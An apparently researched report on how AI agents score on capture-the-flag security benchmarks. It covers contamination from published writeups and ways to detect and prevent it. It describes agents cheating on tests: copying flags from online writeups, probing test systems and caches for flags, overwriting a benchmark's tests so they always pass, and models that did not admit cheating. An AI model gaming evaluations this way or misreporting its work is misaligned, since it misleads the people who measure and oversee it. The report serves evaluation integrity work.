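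RAND, a non-profit research organisation, has examined whether AI lets people without security skills carry out attacks. In an earlier study, it gave novices and more technical users up to eight hours on a set of CTF challenges, with help from the chatbots of August 2025. AI made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a second test of the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

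In the second test, the researchers ran the agent themselves, with no novice participants. They used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in when a process got stuck. A beginner could probably do the same, though some might not notice the problem. The models were also newer and worked as agents instead of giving advice in a chat, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

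In one case, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning that agents could exploit systems that earlier attackers had damaged. It is also a flaw in a benchmark, because the second model had an easier task. Evaluators can avoid it by resetting every target between runs.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTFs may be close to saturation and that future tests should include people who actively defend the systems. Such tests would be more realistic but would cost more, and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. Evaluators would then have to measure that skill as carefully as they measure the skill of teams in a competition.

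## What published solutions do to AI scores

A model can score higher on old challenges because it has become better at hacking or because it has seen the answers. Writeups for the Cybench challenges were online the whole time that scores rose from seven solves in 2024 to a perfect score in 2026. It is hard to say how much of such a rise comes from seeing the answers, partly because a model can also learn real skills from a writeup.

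### How a solution reaches a model

Players post writeups on blogs, CTFtime and code-sharing sites such as GitHub. AI companies train their models on huge collections of web pages and code, which can easily include those writeups. The benchmark is another source of answers if its flags are published along with the challenges.

The dates often make this kind of overlap plausible. NYU CTF Bench contains challenges from 2017 to 2023. Lee and colleagues report that the training data of the three models they tested ran until April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and early 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dates alone don't prove that any of these models trained on the solutions.

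Developers can filter benchmark material out of their training data. *MiST* (2026) reports removing about 3.8% of a security model's candidate training data this way, but acknowledges that the filters can't rule out paraphrased material. Paraphrases are common among CTF solutions because several players often describe the same solution in their own words. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that outsiders can't check for overlap at all when developers keep their training data secret.

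A model can take different things from a writeup. In Back to the Past, one of the Cybench challenges, a website's owner has left its version history on the server, and the flag is in an old version. A model that trained on a writeup might later recall:

- the flag, which it can submit without looking at the website;
- the solution path, meaning that this particular website has an exposed version history with the flag in it;
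- the general technique of checking websites for an exposed version history.

Evaluators want to measure only the technique. *Benchmark Contamination* also counts a new test item as contaminated if it follows a familiar template. That standard would be too strict for CTFs, because human players practise on old challenges and reuse the tricks. But the teams in the original contest had never seen the specific challenge, so a model that has memorised the steps to solve it has an advantage they lacked.

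### Training on writeups on purpose

Some researchers deliberately use writeups as training data. For *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues collected 6,188 writeups of 4,610 challenges from CTFtime. Most of the original challenges were no longer running, so the researchers used a language model to simulate them. One copy of the model played a hacker who had only the challenge description. Another copy, which had the writeup and the flag, played the computer. It made up plausible responses to each command and could give a small hint when the hacker got stuck. The researchers kept 9,464 of the simulated sessions that ended with the right flag and trained other models on them.

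*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 658 working challenges from a public archive. Models attempted them, sometimes with a writeup as a hint. The researchers then removed the hints from 486 successful sessions and used those sessions for training. The table shows the effects of the hints and the training on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model.

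| Benchmark | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (91 challenges) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The gain from Cyber-Zero is 11.4 percentage points. CTF-Dojo reports a gain of 11.6 points from a starting score of 20.3%. The table uses a starting score of 22.0%, which also appears elsewhere in the CTF-Dojo paper and makes the gain 9.9 points.

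Cyber-Zero left out writeups from every competition in the three benchmarks, and CTF-Dojo removed challenges that the benchmarks also contained, so the models probably learned something general. But not all of the improvement was in hacking skill. One small model went from 0% to 46% on InterCode-CTF after Cyber-Zero training, while a closely related model of the same size scored 34% without such training. The first model had probably been failing to use the agent software properly, and the training fixed that. Qwen3 may also have seen the benchmarks' solutions in its original training, which the researchers couldn't control.

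The CTF-Dojo study also found that writeups helped models even with the flags removed, raising the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. Only 150 of the 658 challenges had a matching writeup. If the whole increase came from those, the writeups raised the solve rate on them by about 33 percentage points.

### Old challenges compared with live ones

Lee and colleagues compared the same agents on old and new challenges to estimate how published solutions affect benchmark scores. They combined three models with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed three attempts per challenge at about $3 each. The old challenges were 180 from NYU CTF Bench, and the new ones came from the five live competitions of 2025.

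| Model | Agent program | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

The gap is probably not due to chance. The average combination solved 26 of the 180 old challenges and 11 of about 176 live ones, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time.

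But the live challenges may have been harder. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) raises the same problem for software tests, where comparing an old benchmark with a new one also changes the tasks, so the gap in scores doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. Lee and colleagues tried to check difficulty using CTFtime weights, which averaged 39.64 for the live events and 31.64 for the NYU events. They concluded that the two sets were broadly comparable, with the live one somewhat harder.

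These weights mostly reflect players' views of quality, though, and three of the five live events had weights just under 25, the cap for new events. The SekaiCTF results are a better sign that difficulty played a part. Only one of the six combinations solved anything there, and SekaiCTF also supplied some of the hardest challenges in Cybench. The share of human teams that solved each challenge would have allowed a fairer comparison, but Lee and colleagues don't report it for either set.

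If difficulty explained none of the gap, a simple formula shows how much the models must have remembered. Suppose a model can honestly solve a fraction s of the challenges and remembers the solutions to a fraction m of the rest. Its score is then

s + (1 − s)m

With s at 6.3%, a score of 14.4% requires m to be about 9%. With the same m, a model that could solve 90% of the challenges without remembering any solutions would score only 90.9%. Lee and colleagues tested models that were already old when they published in May 2026, so a doubling of the score is a poor guide to how much contamination helps the best models now. However, newer models may remember more, and the formula assumes that models remember solutions to hard and easy challenges equally well.

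Lee and colleagues also report that the ranking of the models stayed the same: GPT-4.1 first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third. This is weak evidence that old benchmarks are still reliable for comparing models, because three models can finish in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree one time in six. With D-CIPHER alone, GPT-4.1 fell from first on the old challenges to joint last on the live ones, although only one challenge separated it from Gemini.

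### Telling a model not to use what it remembers

Lee and colleagues also tried to separate memory from skill on the same challenges. They reran D-CIPHER on NYU CTF Bench with an added instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge" and asked the model to rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1 fell from 26 solves to 17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23 to 18. Their combined total fell from 49 of 360 to 35, a relative drop of 29%.

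A simple test for the difference between two proportions gives

z = (49/360 − 35/360) / √(2p(1 − p)/360) ≈ 1.6

where p is the combined solve rate of 11.7%. A difference of this size would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best. Because both versions attempted the same challenges, a test that matched the results challenge by challenge could be more sensitive, but it would need to know which challenges each version solved.

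A language model's knowledge of security comes almost entirely from its training, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have to give up techniques it needs, which may explain some of the 14 lost solves. But a model can't forget a solution on request, and may use it without any sign of doing so. The drop could therefore overstate or understate the effect of contamination.

### Agents that search for the answers

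Contamination is hard to observe, but answer retrieval can be seen in an agent's logs. Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on NYU CTF Bench with all three models. Its solves rose from 68 (12.59%) to 130 (24.07%) out of a possible 540. They counted 71 cases of cheating in the logs. The agent copied a flag from a web page or code repository in 63 of them, and found a writeup and followed its solution in the other eight.

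The 71 cases could account for all 62 extra solves, although some may be repeated attempts at the same challenge. The agent also used search legitimately. On one challenge from 2023, it looked up common ways of attacking programs, then analysed the challenge's program and carried out the attack itself. The version without web search also solved that challenge.

This experiment shows what an agent can find, but not how often agents look for answers unprompted. Lee and colleagues required the agent to begin with a web search, and their example plan for at least one category suggested researching "techniques and solutions". That plan could reasonably be taken as permission to read a writeup.

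Other audits of agents' logs have produced very different rates:

- NIST found that at least 0.3% of its Cybench runs ended in a solution from an online flag or walkthrough.
- Milner and colleagues found that the model had remembered or looked up 17 of 1,056 captured flags, or 1.6%.
- AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked attempted forbidden shortcuts in its cyber tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, which include 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.
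- Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found cheating in the runs behind 78 of 210 correct flags, or 37.1%.

These rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. NIST counted only successful cheating, as a share of all runs. AISI also counted failed attempts and attacks on the test system. Kouremetis and colleagues, of the security firm Dreadnode, looked only at runs that produced a correct flag and counted a run as cheating if the agent had searched for the solution, whether or not it used what it found. They also gave the agents a search tool and, in the basic version of the test, did not forbid them to use it to find answers.

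In the study, 22 models attempted 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions. The basic instructions didn't mention cheating, the standard ones forbade it, and the severe ones listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instructions | Correct flags | Without cheating | With cheating | Success rate without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 210 | 132 | 78 | 26.1% |
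| Standard | 204 | 174 | 30 | 36.0% |
| Severe | 185 | 174 | 11 | 34.4% |

The standard row covers 21 models, because one model stopped without attempting the challenges.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the 41.5% success rate under the basic instructions and the 26.1% rate without cheating to score inflation. This probably overstates the inflation, because an agent that searches for a writeup might have solved the challenge anyway. Many evidently could have, since the number of solves without cheating rose once the researchers forbade searching. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, captured 19 flags under the basic instructions, only eight of them without cheating, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as a score inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard instructions, it captured 20 without cheating.

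A better estimate compares the basic success rate of 41.5% with the 34.4% that agents achieved honestly under the severe instructions, which suggests that cheating added about seven points instead of 15. This estimate is still rough because each agent attempted each challenge only once, and the researchers calculate that chance alone could change a model's total by about four challenges. The model may also have remembered the solution in some of the honest solves.

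The wording probably explains why these instructions didn't reduce honest solves, while Lee and colleagues' instruction reduced solves overall. A ban on searching for a writeup leaves an agent free to use everything it knows about security. But it doesn't stop all cheating. With the severe instructions, runs with improper web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents probed the test system for the flag rose from 15 to 20.

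### Tracing where a flag came from

The method that Milner and colleagues published in August 2026, CTF-Abacus, checks each solve separately. It turns an agent's log into a single list of actions and results in time order, then finds the first point at which the flag appears. Two AI judges look for an earlier step in which the agent really attacked the target. The classification depends on where the flag first appeared:

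- If it came from the target after an attack, the solve is genuine.
- If it came from the target without an attack, the agent probably found it lying exposed.
- If it came from an outside source, the agent looked it up.
- If it appeared only in the model's reasoning, a human reviewer decides how the model got it.

In one run on InterCode-CTF, DeepSeek V4 Pro was supposed to download a program and get the flag from its help text. The download failed every time, so the model never ran the program. It then described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website in the Back to the Past challenge, so it found the organisers' writeup on GitHub and took the flag from there.

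A model that submits a correct flag without doing the work to find it is unlikely to have guessed it. NIST found that every model in its analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench challenge, and none succeeded.

Of the 1,056 captured flags, 72.9% were supported by a demonstrated attack and 10.9% by reasoning that human reviewers accepted. The other 171 flags (16.2%) had neither. Flaws in the challenges exposed 151 of these, while the model remembered nine and looked up eight. On this evidence, such flaws produced many more undeserved solves than published solutions did.

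One of the flawed challenges is Robust CBC, which took the first human team nearly 25 hours to solve. All six models in the study captured its flag without the intended attack, because the flag was directly exposed. The 2024 models all failed this challenge, so either they missed the exposed flag or the flaw was introduced in a later copy. Either way, a model that has solved Robust CBC hasn't necessarily done work that would take people 25 hours, and estimates of AI progress that rely on this challenge are likely to be too high.

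The 17 remembered or looked-up flags give only a minimum for how much published solutions affect scores. If a model remembers the solution path and then carries out the attack, CTF-Abacus counts the solve as genuine because the log shows a real attack. The writeup experiment for CTF-Dojo suggests that this kind of help can be large.

There is also no easy substitute for reading the whole log. Milner and colleagues tried a detector that looked for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It matched 28.2% of the solves with a demonstrated attack and 29.0% of those with no support, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of a proper analysis or reveal a flag that the organisers left in plain view.

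Requiring a demonstrated attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed how the models ranked. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. This is a reason to doubt that flawed scores still rank models correctly, although there were only six models and their scores may have been close.

### Other ways to detect contamination

The simplest test for a memorised flag is to change the flag. If the model submits the original, it must have remembered or copied it. Changing the flag is easy when a server holds it in a file, but harder when it is encrypted inside the challenge, because the evaluator then has to rebuild the files. A model that remembers the steps of the solution can still use them to find the new flag.

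Evaluators can disguise the path a little by changing other details. CTF-Dojo varied file locations, network ports and irrelevant code between attempts. Over four attempts per challenge, DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 challenges with these changes and 156 without them, although a model that depended on memorised details should do worse after such changes. One reason the paper gives is that some challenges had been set up wrongly, and a new setup sometimes worked. Evaluators therefore need to explain a change in score carefully before treating it as evidence about contamination.

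Another approach compares challenges released before and after a model's training cutoff. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on programming problems from two websites. The models did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, but only if the problems were older than the cutoff. This pattern is more convincing evidence of contamination than a comparison of old and new scores, because a general rise in difficulty would affect well-known and obscure problems alike.

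An evaluator could apply the same idea to CTFs by comparing challenges that have many writeups with those that have few:

effect = (many − few, before the cutoff) − (many − few, after the cutoff)

Suppose a model solves 40% of the challenges with many writeups and 20% of those with few among challenges released before the cutoff, and 25% and 15% among those released after it. Easier challenges get more writeups because more teams solve them, which would account for the 10-point gap after the cutoff. The other 10 points of the earlier gap would be the effect of having seen solutions. With 100 challenges in each of the four groups, however, the estimate would have a standard error of 8.5 points, too large to confirm a 10-point effect. With 400 in each group, or 1,600 in total, the standard error would be about four points. Cybench has 40 challenges, far too few for this comparison.

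*PentestEval* (2025) reports little sign of contamination in security testing. Models had no consistent advantage on tasks based on software flaws that became public before their training cutoff. But a notice about a flaw in a real product helps much less than a complete solution to a CTF challenge, so the result may not apply to CTFs.

Asking the model whether it cheated is less reliable. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore has people review the logs for its published results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected those results.

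Even a careful review of the logs can't detect when a model uses a memorized solution without writing that it remembers it. Under the log-auditing rules in *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training security models, a "clean" verdict therefore doesn't rule out invisible cheating.

### Corrections to Cybench scores

Some published Cybench scores have been lowered because of contamination. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* includes a chart, with data credited to Cybench, in which the best score rises from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. According to a note below the chart, some older models' results "have been adjusted downwards due to data contamination". The note doesn't identify the models or give the size of the corrections.

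If the newer scores have the same problem, lowering only the older ones makes progress look faster than it was. Many of the scores in the chart come from companies' own system cards. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the reports of the seven companies whose models they tested and found that four evaluate hacking skill: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. None of the four reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering tests for cheating and excluded the affected runs, but it didn't apply the same check to the model's cybersecurity tests.

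## Keeping solutions unpublished and still checking that challenges work

Evaluators would have less contamination to look for if solutions were never published online. Some platforms restrict writeups, and some evaluators keep whole tests private. But a detailed public solution is good evidence that a challenge works, so hiding it makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find.

### Who can still read a protected solution

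A gated writeup is one that only a restricted group can read, such as organisers, registered players or subscribers. Gating is one of several ways to keep solutions away from a model, and some of the others leave the solutions public.

| Method | Who can still read the solution | How long the protection lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Using contests held after a model's training cutoff | Everyone | Permanently for that model, but only until developers train newer ones on later data |
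| Delaying writeups | Organisers and teams that solved the challenge | Until the release date |
| Banning solutions to active challenges | The platform, solvers and their teammates | Until the platform retires the challenge |
| Limiting writeups to subscribers or business customers | Anyone with access | Until a reader copies them elsewhere |
| Encrypting the solution | Anyone with the password | Until someone posts the password or the contents |
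| Adding a marker string | Everyone | As long as AI developers filter out marked pages |
| Commissioning private challenges | The author, the evaluator and often the company whose model takes the test | Until someone leaks or releases them |

Marker strings are the easiest protection to add, but they are also among the easiest to defeat. The challenge's author puts a long random code in a file and asks AI developers to exclude any document containing it from training data. Developers don't have to comply, and a player who explains the same challenge on a blog won't include the code. The string can also help show whether a model has trained on a marked page. A model that can reproduce the string almost certainly has, but one that can't may have too.

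Encrypting a solution keeps it from crawlers that only collect readable text. But if the author prints the password beside the archive for other researchers, an agent with a browser can use it too. The author can instead use the challenge's flag as the password, so that only people who have solved the challenge can read the solution. This stops working once somebody posts the flag. It is also weak if the flag contains a guessable joke, because anyone with the archive can guess as many times as they like.

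A locked archive may not protect its contents from changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark that kept its test files in a password-protected archive the agent could reach. An agent without the password could still list the files and overwrite them, so it could replace the real tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

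### Recent contests as a substitute for secrecy

For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests, from 2022 to 2024, to reduce the chance that models had trained on the solutions, which anyone could read on GitHub. Six of the eight models they tested had published training cutoffs between August and December 2023. Those six made 21 solves in total without step-by-step questions, all on challenges released after the model's own cutoff. If the published cutoffs are accurate, none of the 21 came from a memorised writeup.

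Of the eight models, Mixtral had no published training cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first with seven solves, was the only one with a known cutoff after the newest challenges were released. Its cutoff was April 2024, a month after Hack The Box released them, so it could have trained on solutions to all 40 challenges in the set. Five of its seven solves were on the newest challenges, though there was only about a month for writeups of those to spread before the cutoff.

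Evaluators can sometimes choose from many months of contests newer than a model's training data. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with training data up to June 2024, which left about ten months of contests. Comparing several models is harder, because a fair set of contests has to be newer than the latest cutoff among them. Evaluators will need another set for next year's models, and the scores from the two years won't be directly comparable. The newest contests they can use are those still in progress.

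Evaluators who use recent contests still have to control web access during the test. Inspect Evals, the UK government's public collection of AI tests, includes a version of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that can run in two kinds of isolated environment. One gives the agent unrestricted internet access, and users must acknowledge the risk before starting it. The other lets users control which sites the agent can reach.

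### Platform rules and licences

Hack The Box's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 1 April, prohibits users from sharing solutions, flags or hints for any active challenge or event. The company treats a challenge as retired once it no longer counts towards season points or active rankings, and anyone may then publish a writeup or video about it for educational purposes.

Exam content and challenges made exclusively for business customers stay protected for longer. Users may never share exam content, and they may not share the business challenges outside the customer's organisation, even after the challenges retire. Staff within the organisation may discuss solutions and write internal guides. These solutions have the longest protection of any on the platform, but every authorised user at every customer may still be able to read them.

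The protected challenges would make good test material, but evaluators can't use them freely. Hack The Box bans using its challenges, writeups and flags to train, test or benchmark AI systems without its agreement. Its *User Agreement* (2026) extends the ban to material obtained from third parties, and the company treats a breach as an infringement of its intellectual property. Cybench includes 17 Hack The Box challenges that the company itself put on GitHub in 2024, so an evaluator who wants to reuse them would have to work out which terms apply.

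The ban on training is hard to enforce once players post solutions on ordinary websites. Hack The Box can suspend a player who breaks its rules, but an AI company that copies the text of that player's blog may not have an account to suspend.

Other training platforms have similar rules. PentesterLab prohibits using its exercises and solutions to train or benchmark AI. TryHackMe (2026) explains the rules on flags and solutions in its August policy by saying that "a challenge that everyone already has the answer to teaches nobody anything."

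A licence can rule out a challenge even when its files and solution are public. In March 2026, the maintainers of Inspect Evals removed MOTP from their version of Cybench, leaving 39 of the 40 challenges, because they were concerned about its licence, the GPL. The GPL lets anyone copy and change software but requires people who pass on a modified version to use the same licence, which can be awkward for a collection that uses different terms. The removal was unrelated to MOTP's quality as a test, so an evaluator saves work by checking licences before assessing difficulty or solve shares.

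### How protected solutions get out

Every team that solves a challenge knows the answer, whatever the organisers do with the official writeup. Suppose each of those teams has a 5% chance of posting the solution publicly. If n teams solve the challenge, the chance that at least one posts it is

1 − 0.95^n

If each team that solves a challenge independently has a 5% chance of publishing its solution, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for a challenge with two solves, 81% for Empties, the ASIS CTF challenge that 32 teams solved, and practically certain for a challenge with 300 solves. Real teams don't decide independently, since a prize for the best writeup would encourage many of them at once. Still, contests with more teams give more reliable solve shares but also have more people who could reveal the answers. Within a contest, solutions to the hardest challenges are likely to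 stay private longest.

Solutions also circulate in chat before they appear on a website. In *Streaming / Writeups / Walkthrough Guidelines*, an older Hack The Box help page, Gordon told players they could share solutions on a 20-person team server or in a private team channel, but not on a public Discord server. Such sharing is sensible for people who are learning together, but it means that dozens of people who never solved a challenge may have read its solution, and any of them can copy the text elsewhere.

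The ban on public posts doesn't always hold either. In *Live machines' writeups were not published at Internet before*, an undated post on Hack The Box's forum, a player returning after three years reports finding many detailed writeups of machines that were still live, and says there were none during their earlier time on the site. One person's account isn't enough to establish how common such leaks are, but a single leaked page can spoil a challenge for an agent that can search the web.

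Even if nobody leaks a solution, the idea behind it may already be public. MOTP depends partly on a quirk of the PHP programming language, which can treat two values of different types as equal when comparing them. Keeping MOTP's writeup private wouldn't remove the many public explanations of that quirk. This is a problem mainly when a private challenge closely copies a public one, since a model can then reuse the whole solution with a few changes.

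Published solutions can inflate scores on other kinds of AI tests too. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to examine 494 successful runs on Frontier Science and found misleading scores in 331. In most of these, the agent had found the research paper behind the question and copied its solution. In a subset that the researchers labelled by hand, answers that closely matched the paper scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for the rest. The audit didn't include CTFs, but a "new" challenge adapted from an old contest could have the same weakness.

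Evaluators who test a closed model through its developer's service reveal private challenges to that company. The company receives the challenge description, the contents of every file the agent reads, the output of every command and, if the agent succeeds, a complete solution. It may promise not to keep this record or train on it, but evaluators usually have no way to check. They can avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own computers, but the strongest models are closed.

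### Why evaluators want detailed writeups

Zhang and colleagues gave contests higher scores for more detailed writeups when assessing them for Cybench, so a contest whose organiser kept the solutions secret to protect future tests would have lost marks.

The researchers had good reasons for this preference. Old challenges often need several servers and specialised tools, and when every model fails one, it can be hard to tell whether the challenge is difficult or broken. With a writeup, the evaluator can carry out the attack and check whether the flag appears.

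Writeups also let evaluators give partial credit. MOTP is a website that asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. Zhang and colleagues divided the attack into five questions: which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw that lets an attacker bypass the codes, which operator causes the flaw, what type of value exploits it, and what the flag is. In one run, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the flaw but answered the other four questions correctly, including the flag, and scored 0.8. Evaluators need to know the solution to write such questions, and someone who reads all five learns most of the attack.

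With a public solution, any researcher can repeat these checks. With a secret one, outsiders have only the evaluator's word that a challenge works.

### Broken challenges in NYU CTF Bench

The NYU CTF Bench team checked the benchmark's challenges by hand before releasing it in 2024. But when Lee and colleagues prepared it for their own experiments, they classified 26 challenges as needing modification. They counted 210 challenges, ten more than the original paper describes.

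| Problem | Challenges | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Files needed to start the challenge's server were missing | 9 | 6 repaired |
| The setup relied on internal networks or web addresses that no longer worked | 7 | 4 or 5 repaired |
| Essential challenge files were missing | 5 | None repaired |
| The challenge had an unusual format that looked deliberate | 5 | Left as they were |

For the second group, Lee and colleagues report five repairs but name only four. The challenges in the last group aren't really broken. The group includes challenges with fake flags or hidden files, which the original authors seem to have added to mislead players. One of these is Cell, which has the benchmark's highest difficulty rating.

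That leaves 21 faulty challenges, or 10% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved as supplied, a perfect model would score 90%, and an evaluator might conclude that the remaining 10% was too hard for it.

Lee and colleagues write that they rebuilt the challenges they could and excluded the rest. But their final set has 180 challenges, exactly the number left after removing all 26 and another four they had used during development. So it seems the repaired challenges didn't count towards their scores either.

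Some of these faults may have appeared after 2024 because an outside website shut down or a file disappeared, so an initial check is not enough. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in OSWorld, a test of how well agents use ordinary computer programs. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, and one leading agent's score on that section was 28 percentage points too low.

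Lee and colleagues could find the faults because NYU CTF Bench is public. If its creators had kept the challenges and solutions private, a model's failure on a challenge with a missing file would have looked like any other failure.

### Flags that models can reach by another route

A working solution shows that a challenge can be solved, but not that the intended attack is the only way to solve it. While testing Cybench, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent had retrieved a flag from a cache, where the challenge's setup software had accidentally left a copy. The challenge's solution still worked, so checking it wouldn't have revealed the leak. They found the leak by reading the agents' runs and fixed it by clearing the cache each time the challenge started. Testing Cybench's solutions also didn't reveal the exposed flag that Milner and colleagues later found in Robust CBC.

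Private tests have the same problem. OpenAI's evaluation of o1-preview included a broken CTF challenge, and the model got the flag through a weakness in the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the challenge. OpenAI disclosed this in its report, which Zhang and colleagues cite. Without that disclosure, outsiders would probably have counted the result as a normal solve.

Evaluators can look for shortcuts by testing an agent with no hacking ability. For a CTF, this could be a short program that searches every file it can read for text in the flag format and submits whatever it finds. Any challenge it solves is either extremely easy or flawed. Zhu and colleagues used the same idea on τ-bench, a customer service test, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Those tasks involved impossible requests, such as changing a ticket that couldn't be changed, and the benchmark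 counted an unchanged database as success.

### The 2025 checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into a checklist of 43 items. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* divides them into three groups, which cover whether the scoring recognises success, whether success requires the intended skill, and how well the developers report the benchmark's limits. Among other things, developers should verify that every task is solvable, include a program that solves all the tasks automatically, and make sure that an agent can't pass by exploiting a flaw in the implementation.

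Under the checklist, developers should also publish at least part of the benchmark, take measures against contamination, such as keeping a private set of tests, and plan to update the tasks. Because partial publication is enough, they can do all three. For example, an evaluator could publish half of the challenges with solutions, so that outsiders can judge their quality, and keep the other half secret. Outsiders would then have to assume that the secret half was equally well made.

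Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, including Cybench:

| Part of the checklist | Cybench's result | Items it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring recognises success | 2 of 2 | None |
| Success requires the intended skill | 10 of 10 | None |
| Reporting | 9 of 13 | Preventing contamination, planning updates, reporting statistical uncertainty, testing a trivial agent |

Cybench got full marks for showing that its challenges worked and none for keeping the solutions out of training data, as one would expect of a benchmark that chose contests for their public writeups. Zhu and colleagues gave it no credit for using recent contests. That is harsh given how well recency protected most of the 2024 results, but reasonable for a benchmark that evaluators still used two years later.

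A point for having no exploitable flaws means only that the reviewers didn't find any. Cybench received that point in 2025, a year before Milner and colleagues reported the exposed flag in Robust CBC. Andy Zhang and Percy Liang helped create both the checklist and Cybench, so the review was not fully independent.

The checklist was more useful when a benchmark's developers applied it themselves. CVE-Bench, another project by Zhu and several of the same colleagues, tests whether agents can attack web applications with known flaws. One type of attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The benchmark had accepted any attempt in which the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had paused, and this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In trial runs, agents also passed another test suspiciously often. The developers found that agents could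 connect directly to a server they were supposed to reach only through the web application they were attacking. Blocking direct connections lowered success rates by 10 points.

### Private solutions and what outsiders take on trust

Evaluators can check automatically that a challenge works without publishing its solution. The organiser gives the evaluator the challenge, its flag and a script that carries out the attack. The evaluator's system starts a fresh copy of the challenge, runs the script and compares the last line of output with the stored flag. If they match, the challenge worked on that day.

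Zhang and colleagues wrote a public solution script for each Cybench challenge, which runs automatically as part of the benchmark's software tests. For challenges with servers, another program checks that each server is running. Inspect Evals also has a command that runs the stored solutions for the challenges that have them. These tests would work with unpublished scripts too, so an evaluator with a private benchmark could run them every night and catch missing files or servers that are down before testing a model.

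Organisers who require writeups from prize winners already have solutions from people who had not seen the challenge before. They could pass these to an evaluator who agrees not to publish them. The writeups would also help reveal unintended ways to solve a challenge, because competing teams often take different approaches. The organisers would also have to ask the winners not to share their solutions.

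Someone has to read the scripts to confirm that they get the flag from the challenge each time, because a script that simply prints the flag would also pass the test. Where the flag is easy to change, changing it before the test is a good check, since a script that carries out a real attack will return the new flag. A reviewer has to do any steps that are hard to automate, such as recognising a picture, by hand.

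But outsiders can't see any of this. If an evaluator reports that all 100 private solutions worked, readers have to trust that the scripts really attack the challenges, that no flag is in a file the agent can open, and that nobody has given the solutions to the company whose model is being tested. They also have to trust the evaluator's description of how hard the challenges are.

An independent auditor can replace some of that trust. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, picks challenges at random and solves them by following the writeups. If 21 of 210 challenges were faulty, as in NYU CTF Bench, an auditor who checked 20 would have an 89% chance of finding at least one fault. That would show that the benchmark needed work but would leave most of the faults undiscovered. Checking every challenge takes much longer and adds another person who knows all the answers.

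The evaluator can also publish a cryptographic hash of each private file, a short fingerprint that practically no other file will match. When the evaluator retires the challenges and releases the solutions, anyone can confirm that these are the files from the original test and check them for mistakes. The hash doesn't show whether a challenge was any good, so readers can't judge that until the release, when the scores may be a year old and the models out of use.

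## Testing AI in competitions that are still running

Outsiders have to take less on trust when an evaluator enters a model in a live competition. The organisers release the challenges to everyone at once, the human teams find out whether the challenges work, and no writeups exist yet for a model to have memorised or an agent to look up. This last protection ends when players start posting their solutions. Until then, evaluators can also let agents search the web as freely as human players do.

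### New challenges with old ideas

Reworr and colleagues write that GPT-5 could not have memorised the challenges they gave it in 2025 because the challenges were new. That probably holds for the flags and the complete solutions, but a new challenge can still rely on a familiar idea.

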